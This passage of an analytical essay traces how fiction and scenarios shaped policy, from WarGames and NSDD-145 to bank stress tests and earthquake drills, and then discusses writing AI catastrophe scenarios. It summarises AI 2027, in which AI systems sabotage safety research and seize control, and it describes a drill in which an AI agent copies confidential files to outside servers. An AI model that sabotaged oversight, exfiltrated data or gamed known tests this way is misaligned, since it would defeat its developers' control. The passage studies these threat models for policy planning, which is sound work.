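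The film most plausibly affected when the policy was revised and how senior the people involved were. Reagan's question made the country's most senior officer give an answer, and it won the president's support for people who already wanted a stronger policy. It may also have helped them to extend the policy to computers. But some revision of Carter's directive was likely anyway, because the NSA had the expertise, the ambition and soon a draft, and White House staff were sympathetic. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, though he accepts that *WarGames* stayed on the president's mind.

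The policy also addressed a different danger from the film's central one. *WarGames* is largely about the risk of letting a computer decide when to launch missiles. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, whom the writers met at NORAD, loved that message and complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the loop so he could act faster. The published text of NSDD-145 contains nothing about launch decisions. Reagan's question was broad enough to cover both dangers, but it went to an official whose expertise was in interception and break-ins. An author hoping to prompt a review of automated launch would have had to count the directive as a failure.

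### How Congress responded

The first reviews were mixed. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's audit office, called the directive a positive step towards a policy framework. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records objections to the NSA's role and to the way the White House had made the policy. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas said that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Representative Dan Glickman pointed out that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive.

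Glickman's first bill to put a civilian agency in charge failed in 1986 because it fell short of a two-thirds majority. The administration strengthened his case that October, when the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986) under NSDD-145. The policy defined "sensitive" to include economic, financial, agricultural and many other kinds of information. A deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. Database companies, bankers, engineers and civil liberties lawyers all objected, and Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiations with Congress.

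The *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed in January 1988, gave the National Bureau of Standards responsibility for protecting unclassified information in federal computers. The NSA kept its role in classified systems and would advise on unclassified ones. The act also required agencies to write security plans and train their staff. Latham and the NSA's director had testified that the bill would duplicate work already under way.

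The directive's main grant of power lasted little more than three years. Its drafters had convinced the one reader whose signature they needed but had left out the legislators who could undo it. Their defeat was only partial. EPIC describes a 1989 agreement through which the NSA tried to recover some of its authority, and a letter from the National Security Council (1992) shows that the president signed a revised version of the directive in July 1990.

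The film's wide audience had a more lasting effect, though here too a proposal came before the film. Mandel's *Is this a game, or is it real?* cites the historian Stephanie Schulte's finding that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston notes that congressional hearings on hacking included clips from the film. Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime in October 1984 and replaced it in 1986 with the broader Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law on hacking. But the House had held a hearing on an earlier computer crime bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened, as recorded in the Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems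 Protection Act* (1984).

Publicity also exaggerated the threat from hackers. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials found that people with authorised access posed the greatest threat. Officials who took their idea of the danger from *WarGames* would have guarded the telephone lines and neglected the risk from their own employees.

### Three other leaders and what they saw

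In 1998 President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Judith Miller and William Broad of the New York Times reported that year that he was alarmed enough by the book to ask intelligence experts whether it was credible. In April he met a group of scientists, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had been warning about biological weapons for years. In May he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians.

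There is good evidence that Clinton read the novel and asked about it, because reporters described this within months. The evidence that the novel led to the stockpile is weaker. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Congress had funded training for American cities against such attacks in 1996. As with *WarGames*, the story seems to have led a president to consult experts who already had advice to give. The stockpile has since been renamed, and every later administration has kept it.

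In February 2021 Matt Hancock, then the British health secretary, told the radio station LBC that *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly new virus, had influenced his approach to buying Covid-19 vaccines. He had noticed that the fiercest arguments in the film come after scientists have developed a vaccine, when there is not enough for everyone, and he said he had insisted on ordering enough for every adult. He added that the film was not his main source of advice.

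This is direct testimony about a specific decision, which most such claims lack. But Hancock gave it when the vaccine programme was popular and he had good reason to claim a part in it. The government also had a Vaccine Taskforce, which spread its orders across several manufacturers because nobody knew which vaccines would work. That approach would have led to large orders even if Hancock had never seen the film. The film's makers had wanted to encourage preparation before a pandemic. The social scientist David Kirby told MEL Magazine that the film's scientific advisers, chiefly the virologist Ian Lipkin, took part to wake people up. The effect Hancock describes came nearly ten years after the film, when the pandemic was already under way.

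The case closest to AI policy has the weakest evidence of influence. At Camp David in 2023, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. On 30 October that year, he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if the president wasn't already worried, the film had given him more to worry about.

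Reed claimed only that the film reinforced an existing concern. Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May and independent researchers in June, before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. By 21 July the White House had announced that it was preparing an executive order on AI. At most, the film may have added some urgency to work already in progress. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

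### When the prepared official disagrees

In each of these cases, the person with an answer ready had reason to take the story seriously. *A House of Dynamite*, Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film for Netflix, met the opposite response. In the film, a single nuclear missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, and American interceptors fail to stop it. Characters put the chance of interception at 61% and compare it to a coin toss.

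Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency had prepared an internal memo to rebut the film. The agency wrote that its interceptors had hit every target in tests for more than a decade, which was true, but there had been only four such tests. Interceptors with a 61% chance of success would still hit four targets in a row about one time in seven. Over the programme's history, the interceptors had hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests, or 57%. It is fair to discount the early tests because they used older equipment, but the agency planned the conditions for all the tests.

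The memorandum was meant to prepare the agency's leaders for questions, much as Reagan's staff had prepared answers to *The Day After*. Officials who run a programme that fails in a scenario usually have the best data on it and the strongest motive to defend it. The film-makers' figure held up because it was close to the public test record. If they had invented a 20% success rate for dramatic effect, the agency could easily have dismissed everything else in the film.

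### Who answers the leader

When a story does reach a leader, the leader usually asks whether it could happen, and someone who already knows the subject answers. That person has more influence than the author over what happens next. Latham's answer was broadly right, since later audits found federal computers badly protected, but it also favoured his former agency. A Commerce Department official might have agreed about the danger and proposed a civilian remedy, the kind Congress eventually chose.

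An author who hopes to reach a leader should therefore work out in advance who would receive the question. For a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, that might be a national security adviser, a science adviser or the head of a government AI testing institute, and each would probably see a different problem. It helps to give these officials the technical version first, with a source for every figure, and ask what they would tell the president. If they call the plot impossible, the author can fix the error or prepare a reply. If only one of them takes it seriously, the leader will probably hear only that official's preferred remedy.

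This sequence also depended on one person's attention. Reagan might have chosen another film that weekend, or Vessey might have let the question drop. A successor can also cancel an executive order in a day. For most authors, officials are better first readers. They are easier to reach, they can correct mistakes before the public sees them, and they will have to answer if a president does ask. A leader's interest helps most when a proposal already exists and needs a decision only the leader can make. If the change must outlast that leader, the author also needs readers in the legislature, including some who are likely to object.

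## Attaching the scenario to a decision someone must take

A scenario depends less on a sympathetic leader when officials agree beforehand what someone must do in response to its result. They usually set a threshold, a figure or event that triggers a fixed action. For example, a city might decide to raise its river wall if a model of a once-a-century storm shows water going over the top. The debate about whether to act then happens before anyone knows who will have to pay.

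### The 2009 bank stress test

In early 2009 investors could not tell which large American banks would survive a deeper recession. Ross, Rhee and Metrick (2015), in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, explain that the Treasury wanted banks to lend again, so it had to convince the public that the banks had enough capital. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Federal regulators tested all 19 American banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

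The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a paper on the test's design, describes the imagined recession in six numbers, with almost no story. Output falls by 3.3% in 2009 and grows by 0.5% in 2010, unemployment averages 8.9% and then 10.3%, and house prices fall by 22% and then another 7%. Professional forecasters were expecting unemployment of 8.8% in 2010. Based on the errors in such forecasts since the late 1970s, the regulators put the chance of 10.3% or more at roughly 10%. They wanted conditions that were severe but plausible, and said this was not a worst case. Actual unemployment was higher than the scenario assumed in 2009, at 9.3%, but lower in 2010, at 9.6%.

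Each bank estimated two years of losses on 12 categories of loans and on its securities. The five with the largest trading operations also estimated what they would lose if markets moved as they had in late 2008. Regulators supplied a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, such as 3–4% for prime mortgages and 21–28% for subprime ones, and a bank needed evidence to use a rate outside that range. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists checked the banks' estimates against their own.

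Supervisors then worked out how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010. Tier 1 capital, the broader measure, had to be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. Common equity, the ordinary shareholders' stake, had to be at least 4%. A simplified common equity calculation for two banks uses figures from the Federal Reserve's results paper, also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

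| $ billions | JPMorgan Chase | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in the imagined recession | 97.4 | 86.1 |
| Less losses already recorded in mergers | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| Less earnings and reserves available | 72.4 | 60.0 |
| Remaining loss | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Common equity at the end of 2008 | 87.0 | 33.9 |
| Common equity left | 81.9 | 31.5 |
| Common equity required (4%) | 53.5 | 43.3 |

JPMorgan Chase had larger losses than Wells Fargo but passed easily because it started with far more common equity. Wells Fargo fell about $12 billion short by this calculation, and $17.3 billion short after regulators accounted for tax, dividends on preferred shares and changes in its assets.

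Under the scenario, the 19 banks would lose $599 billion. They would lose 9.1% on their loans, more than American banks lost in any two years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks would be short of capital, by $185 billion in total. Asset sales, share conversions and better earnings since the end of 2008 reduced the gap to $74.6 billion, of which Bank of America accounted for $33.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that several banks had negotiated their figures down before publication.

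The ten banks had 30 days to produce a plan for their regulators to approve, and until early November to raise the capital. The Treasury had promised capital to any eligible bank that could not find private investors, so regulators could announce a shortfall without causing the bank to collapse. They also published each bank's result, although supervisors normally keep such findings strictly confidential, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue. Once investors could see the shortfall, a bank had little to gain by delaying.

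By November the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to an announcement distributed by the Dallas Fed (2009). GMAC, a car lender, could not raise enough privately and took another $3.8 billion from the Treasury in December.

There is strong evidence that the test determined which banks raised capital and how much. It is harder to credit the test with restoring confidence in the banks, because the government was also guaranteeing their debts and the Federal Reserve was lending on a huge scale. The Treasury had also decided to strengthen the banks before anyone wrote the scenario.

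### How the test became annual, and how banks can fit it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the stress test annual for the largest banks. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has required each large bank to hold a stress capital buffer equal to the fall in its capital ratio during the test's imagined recession plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8% in the test, its buffer is at least four percentage points. A bank that dips into the buffer faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

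When a stress test sets banks' capital requirements, banks have a reason to reduce the losses the test predicts, which may not reduce their actual risks. Suppose that two kinds of loan are equally risky, but the Federal Reserve's model predicts losses of 4% on one and 8% on the other. A bank can lower its requirement by switching to the first without becoming any safer. If every bank switches, they will all be exposed to the same error in the model. Partly for this reason, the Federal Reserve kept many details of its models secret for years. Banks objected that secret models made their requirements unpredictable, and their trade groups sued in December 2024.

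The banks have won much of what they wanted. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. The averaging begins in 2028, and the board expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the objections. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that the changes would weaken the test and leave banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, thought the test had become so hollow that it should no longer set capital requirements and should instead be used to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

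The 2026 test also had no immediate consequences. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. Every large bank passed in June, and their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, notes that the buffers would stay the same regardless of the results.

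A test can also miss a danger outside its scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, but the official scenarios of the preceding years had assumed recessions with very low rates. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but passing it would have revealed little about the risk from rising rates. Regulators can limit both problems by publishing the threshold and the penalty in advance, changing the scenario every year, and withholding its details until banks can no longer rearrange their loans.

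### ShakeOut and the Los Angeles ordinances

A southern California earthquake scenario took seven years to lead to a binding rule. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) described a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas fault. A summary in *A Hypothetical Disaster Comes to Life* (2008), from the federal earthquake programme NEHRP, puts the toll at about 1,800 deaths, 50,000 injuries and $213 billion in losses. A later version, *The ShakeOut scenario* (2011), puts the injuries at 53,000 and the losses at $191 billion. About 1,600 fires account for $87 billion of those losses, nearly twice as much as damage from the shaking.

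The team produced a 312-page study for specialists and a 24-page version for everyone else. The scenario was also the basis of a public drill in November 2008, in which more than five million people signed up to practise what they would do in an earthquake. California has repeated the drill every year since. It teaches people to get under a table, but it doesn't strengthen buildings, and it required nothing of landlords.

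That changed after Lucy Jones, the government seismologist who led the study, spent 2014 working in the office of the mayor of Los Angeles, Eric Garcetti. In December the mayor published a plan based on her work, *Resilience by Design*, which covered water supplies and telephone networks as well as buildings. In October 2015 the city council passed an ordinance on two kinds of building that earthquakes had repeatedly brought down. The first was soft-story buildings, which are wood-framed buildings with a weak, open ground floor, often used for parking. The second was older concrete buildings with too little steel reinforcement to bend without breaking.

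Retrofitting was already familiar in Los Angeles, which had required owners to strengthen old brick buildings since 1981. According to NEHRP, the ShakeOut study credited earlier retrofitting with keeping its estimates as low as they were. The ordinance for soft-story and concrete buildings set deadlines for owners. After receiving an order, the owner of a soft-story building had two years to obtain permits and seven to finish the work, according to *City of Los Angeles Releases List of 13,500 Soft First Story Buildings* (Fraijo and Emmen, 2016). Owners of concrete buildings had ten years to submit plans or show that their buildings needed no work, and 25 years to complete any work, according to National Law Review's *Los Angeles Mayor Proposes Mandatory Earthquake Retrofitting*. Their final deadlines therefore fall in the 2040s.

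The city identified 13,821 soft-story buildings and 1,376 concrete ones, though about 7% of each proved exempt. By March 2019, owners had finished work on 14% of the remaining soft-story buildings and none of the concrete ones, according to KFI AM 640's *14% of Soft-Story Structures Compliant With 2015 L.A. Seismic Retrofit Law* (2019). By October 2022, owners had retrofitted 8,000 buildings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. hits $1-billion earthquake milestone* (2022). That is about 63% of the 12,604 soft-story buildings then on the city's list.

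Later progress is hard to measure. *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) found that the city's records listed even City Hall as unretrofitted, although workers had finished strengthening it in 2001. In February 2024, after the newspaper asked about the errors, the city stopped publishing the monthly progress reports that engineers had used to hold officials to account.

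The scenario was only one cause of the ordinance. In the Northridge earthquake of 1994, about 200 soft-story buildings collapsed, and 16 people died in one of them. San Francisco passed its own soft-story law in 2013, and that autumn the Los Angeles Times published an investigation of dangerous concrete buildings. But Los Angeles went more than two decades after Northridge without requiring these retrofits, then required them within a year of publishing a plan drawn up with Jones. The case for her influence is therefore stronger than the case for the scenario's. ShakeOut gave her figures and a public reputation, and her post at city hall let her turn them into a proposal.

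The ordinance also addressed only part of the danger. It should prevent deaths from collapsing buildings, but fire caused the largest losses in the scenario, and a stronger ground floor does little to stop it.

### South Korea's unknown pneumonia

The people who took part in South Korea's outbreak exercise were the ones who would have to respond to a real outbreak, so the country's disease control agency could act on the exercise without a new law. Twenty-two officials and laboratory specialists played it on 17 December 2019. *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (2020) describes the scenario, which the organisers had developed over about three months. A family returns from a trip to China with a mysterious pneumonia. The father and grandfather die, a nurse and several of the father's colleagues fall ill, and tests for known diseases come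 back negative. The players eventually identify a new coronavirus.

The agency already had a procedure for outbreaks of unknown cause, which sorted them into five groups of symptoms and listed the known pathogens to rule out for each. A cluster of illness with no identifiable cause was therefore a trigger for action, and the laboratory task force knew what to do next. The exercise showed that the procedure lacked a test that could detect any coronavirus, including a new one.

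Two weeks later, the Chinese city of Wuhan announced an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia. *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, describes the sequence of events that followed.

| Date in 2020 | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Decided to test suspected cases, and later added a general coronavirus test to the procedure |
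| 7 January | Received samples from its first suspected patient, who tested negative |
| 19–20 January | Found and confirmed the country's first case with the general test |
| 22–24 January | Had the general test running in all 18 regional public laboratories |
| 31 January | Had a test specific to the new virus in those laboratories and at Incheon airport |
| 9 March | Had 118 institutions able to run about 20,000 tests a day |

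*South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020), a Reuters report published by RNZ, gives slightly different dates, including 4 January for the test method. It also quotes Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, calling the match between scenario and outbreak "blind luck". The outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2015 gave the organisers good reason to choose a coronavirus, though not to expect another outbreak that month.

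Most of the preparation predated the exercise. In 2015, MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. *How lessons learned from the 2015 Middle East respiratory syndrome outbreak* (Yang, Noh and colleagues, 2021) lists the reforms that followed, including a round-the-clock emergency centre, more than twice as many national outbreak investigators and a fast route for approving test kits in an emergency, introduced in 2017. That route and the companies that used it explain the 20,000 daily tests in March far better than a one-day exercise does.

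The exercise had a smaller, more believable effect, which was to alert staff to the need for a general coronavirus test shortly before they had to use one. Researchers had published such tests years earlier, so the agency did not have to invent one. Regional laboratories could therefore look for the virus at least a week before they received the specific test. Kim and colleagues worked for the agency and had an interest in reporting a success, but their account is specific and its dates are plausible.

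### What an AI scenario could be attached to

The three cases share most of the same features, although only the stress test had a threshold that the scenario's own result could cross.

| | Bank stress test | Los Angeles retrofits | South Korean exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Bank regulators | City building department | Laboratory task force |
| Threshold | Too little capital left after the imagined recession | A building of a listed age and type | Patients with no identifiable pathogen |
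| Remedy | Raise common equity | Strengthen or demolish | Test for any coronavirus |
| Deadline | Six months | 7 or 25 years | None |

Involving the responsible officials is not enough. Such officials also took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British pandemic exercise, and Hurricane Pam, an American exercise about a storm striking New Orleans, but governments had still not acted on many of the findings when the real disasters came.

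An AI scenario could assign a decision to a specific organisation today if it were limited to something that organisation controls. A developer can shut down its own system, and the European Commission can demand information from developers and fine them. The British and American institutes that test AI models are less suitable because governments set them up without the power to order a developer to stop.

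The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. This threshold is easy to measure, but a model trained with fewer operations may be more dangerous. Several developers have set thresholds for dangerous abilities in their own safety policies. These are closer to the real concern, but the company that sets the threshold usually also runs the test and can revise the policy. It may also train its models to do well on tests it knows about, much as a bank can choose loans that do well in a known financial model.

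Deadlines mostly apply to reporting. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It doesn't set a deadline for fixing the cause.

The remedy is the hardest part to supply. Extra capital helps a bank absorb a loss from almost any cause, but nobody has an equally general safeguard against an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. Narrower remedies include cutting the system's internet access, cancelling its passwords, restoring damaged files from a backup or delaying a release. An author who wants a scenario to trigger action should build it around one of these.

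For example, a regulator could run an unannounced drill in which an AI agent at a developer starts copying confidential files to outside servers at two in the morning. A rule published beforehand might require the company's head of security to cut off every running copy within an hour. A company that took longer would have 90 days to fix the problem and pass a second drill with different details, and until then it could not run the system without a person watching. This drill would test whether the company could stop a system it knew was misbehaving, but testing whether it could detect one that was hiding what it did would require a separate scenario with its own remedy.

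## Writing an AI catastrophe scenario

Once a writer of an AI scenario has chosen a reader and a decision, most of the remaining choices are about form. Four published examples take different forms. *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the American non-profit AI Futures Project, tells a single dated story that splits into two endings. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes what the group thinks governments should do. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, contains the five scenarios mentioned earlier. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each.

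| | *AI 2027* | *Plan A* | *AI Scenarios 2030* | *The future of AI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prediction | Recommendation | Testing policies | Testing policies |
| Form | One story, two endings | One story with long supplements | Five futures | Five stories, ten endings |
| Government action | What the authors expected | What the authors want from the US | No new UK policy | Differs by story |
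| Likelihood | Forecasts beside the text | 5–20%, by the authors' estimate | None given | None given |

### One story or several

In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described how the team made it. He said that people often spoke of an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. He wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Other members drafted parts of the story and made forecasts about computing power and security.

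The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, praises a forecast that Kokotajlo published in 2021. That forecast got much of the next four years right, though it dated American limits on chip exports to China more than a year too late and predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027, and China steals its best model. AI systems then improve themselves and within about a year become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Along the way, staff see signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If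 it votes not to, the systems gain control of the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

The team thought the first ending more likely but worried that publishing it alone would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a good ending that would still hold if making the systems safe took longer than two or three months. Lifland told Filan that they couldn't make the international politics of such an ending believable, and that learning this was useful.

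The Government Office for Science built its scenarios from uncertainties instead of a plot. For its first set, drafted in 2023, it chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. Staff discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13. The 2026 set adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scores every scenario from one to five on each of the six. In the most extreme scenario, Take-Off, AI systems have concealed goals and significant control over critical systems.

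The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 512 combinations. Its staff removed the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with 20 experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry.

A single judgement can remove many futures, even though this procedure looks neutral. The centre ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can already automate AI research, which alone eliminated 128 of the 512 combinations. It also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered them less relevant to policy, not because it thought them unlikely. Anyone who treated the published set as a representative sample would therefore overestimate the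 danger from freely downloadable models.

Branches are most useful when each begins at an event that officials could watch for. In the centre's Plateau scenario, a company called FrontierAI stakes its future on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI settles into modest, useful products. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of hacking. An official who read both would know to ask about the results of the next big training run. A single storyline is better for a leader who will finish only one, but a plan that has to last for years should be tested against several.

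### Prediction or recommendation

A prescriptive scenario, such as *Plan A*, shows what its authors think should be done. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario's central device is a US government that makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that benefits it.

In the story, the United States and China agree to control the supply of advanced chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. By the story's estimate, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The two countries let AI improve under a shared limit, then halt progress in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human experts. They use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI do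 what people intend, and allow superintelligence only in 2040, instead of 2030, when it would have arrived without the deal.

The obvious objection to Plan A is that governments will not carry it out. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo saw roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments did carry it out. Alexander replies that governments in a crisis reach for whatever plausible plan is ready, which is similar to Kingdon's argument about policy windows. Alexander also calls the plan a floor, meaning a standard that rival proposals should have to beat.

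That reply works best if governments can adopt parts of the plan separately. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published proposals for domestic rules, which a government could adopt without trusting China.

Another objection is that the story assumes American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. A reader raised this in a comment on the AI Futures Project announcement, and also asked why a government that feared AI companies would not simply take them over. The AI Futures Project can answer that wise American leadership is a stated premise. But an official who wants to use the plan still has to win over Congress and the companies, a difficulty the premise removes from the story.

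Others doubt that politicians will take such a strange plan seriously. In it, most Americans have lost their jobs by the mid-2030s, and a yearly payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The team partly shared this worry. According to Astral Codex Ten, they moved the method for auctioning galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. Defenders reply that political staff are more likely to read the plan than politicians are, and that any honest account of superintelligence will sound odd. This is a fair defence of the content, but not everyone needs to read all of it. An official deciding whether to track chips needs the chapter on chips, and the yearly payment could go in an appendix.

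A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked what the plan's downsides would be if AI progress turned out to be slow. They would be smaller than they first appear, because a ceiling at the level of the best human experts would not restrict AI that never came close to it. Inspection would still cost several billion dollars at first, and then 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, according to an estimate reported by Rodriguez and Cox. A larger downside might be that governments would have gained power over the industry and would be slow to give it up.

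Readers' hardest problem is telling what the authors want from what they expect. Alexander says that superintelligence follows so soon after people hand some powers of government to AI only "for narrative flow", and that the wait could last until 2100. The title, however, suggests that the authors recommend superintelligence in 2040. A prescriptive scenario could prevent such misreadings by labelling each major event as desired, expected or included for the plot.

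The Government Office for Science avoids the problem by leaving new UK policy out of its scenarios. Officials can read what happens without new policy and then add their own proposal, but they have to work out for themselves how companies and other countries would react to it.

### How much detail to include

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

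Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher figures, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

A good scenario gives reasons for every step, so readers easily overlook that each added step makes the whole scenario less likely. Eight steps, each 80% likely given those before, have about a 17% chance of all happening, while four have about 41%. An author can therefore make a scenario more probable by removing events that the outcome doesn't depend on. Details that make the story more vivid without changing what anyone should do, such as the name of a model, are harmless if readers know they are invented.

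Choosing the most likely event at every point causes a different error. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A cautious author would leave it out of every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises for this reason, though he knew critics would have attacked any particular one. Some details are improbable whatever the author picks. Every specific guess about the AI systems' goals was unlikely, so the team chose a set that Lifland recalled rating at perhaps 10% or 20%.

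A scenario doesn't have to be likely to expose a weakness in a plan, but its author needs a rough idea of its probability. If a plan fails in a sequence of events with a 17% chance of happening, it has at least a 17% chance of failing, which is enough to justify fixing it. Planners can reasonably ignore a sequence with a one-in-a-million chance.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and seeing where the story stops being plausible. The group gives an example from drafting *Plan A*, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The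 group added a crash programme to develop that technology, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. This also changed what the group wanted governments to do now.

The group applies the same test to a law making AI companies pay for harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between running a system it may not control and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to change that choice. The law might still prevent smaller harms, and the group accepts that a policy can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem.

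Scrutiny is better at finding faults than at proving that a plan works, because an author who controls every character can always arrange a success. To limit this, the group asks whether each actor has already done everything that serves its interests. If a country keeps a treaty it would gain by breaking, the story needs a reason. A commenter objected that real leaders often act on pride or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. So it would make sense to run the story twice, once with leaders who follow their interests and once with a leader who doesn't.

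Writing a scenario can also mislead its writers. The group warns of the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine. After a year on one story, its writers can picture it more easily than any other. The group recommends using outside reviewers and writing several scenarios with different starting points.

### Dates, companies and countries

The title of *AI 2027* can mislead readers about its team's forecasts. When the project began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In other words, he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI arriving by then. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing the story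 would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw only about a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly.

The most likely year in a forecast and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the other 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and there is an 80% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

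Few readers noticed the difference. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the year the team had originally considered most likely with newer estimates of a different kind. Some also implied the team had been confident about 2027. The group admits it had not displayed its medians prominently. Lifland told Filan that the title *AI 2027* had contributed to the fixation on one year.

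The estimates themselves moved in both directions.

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
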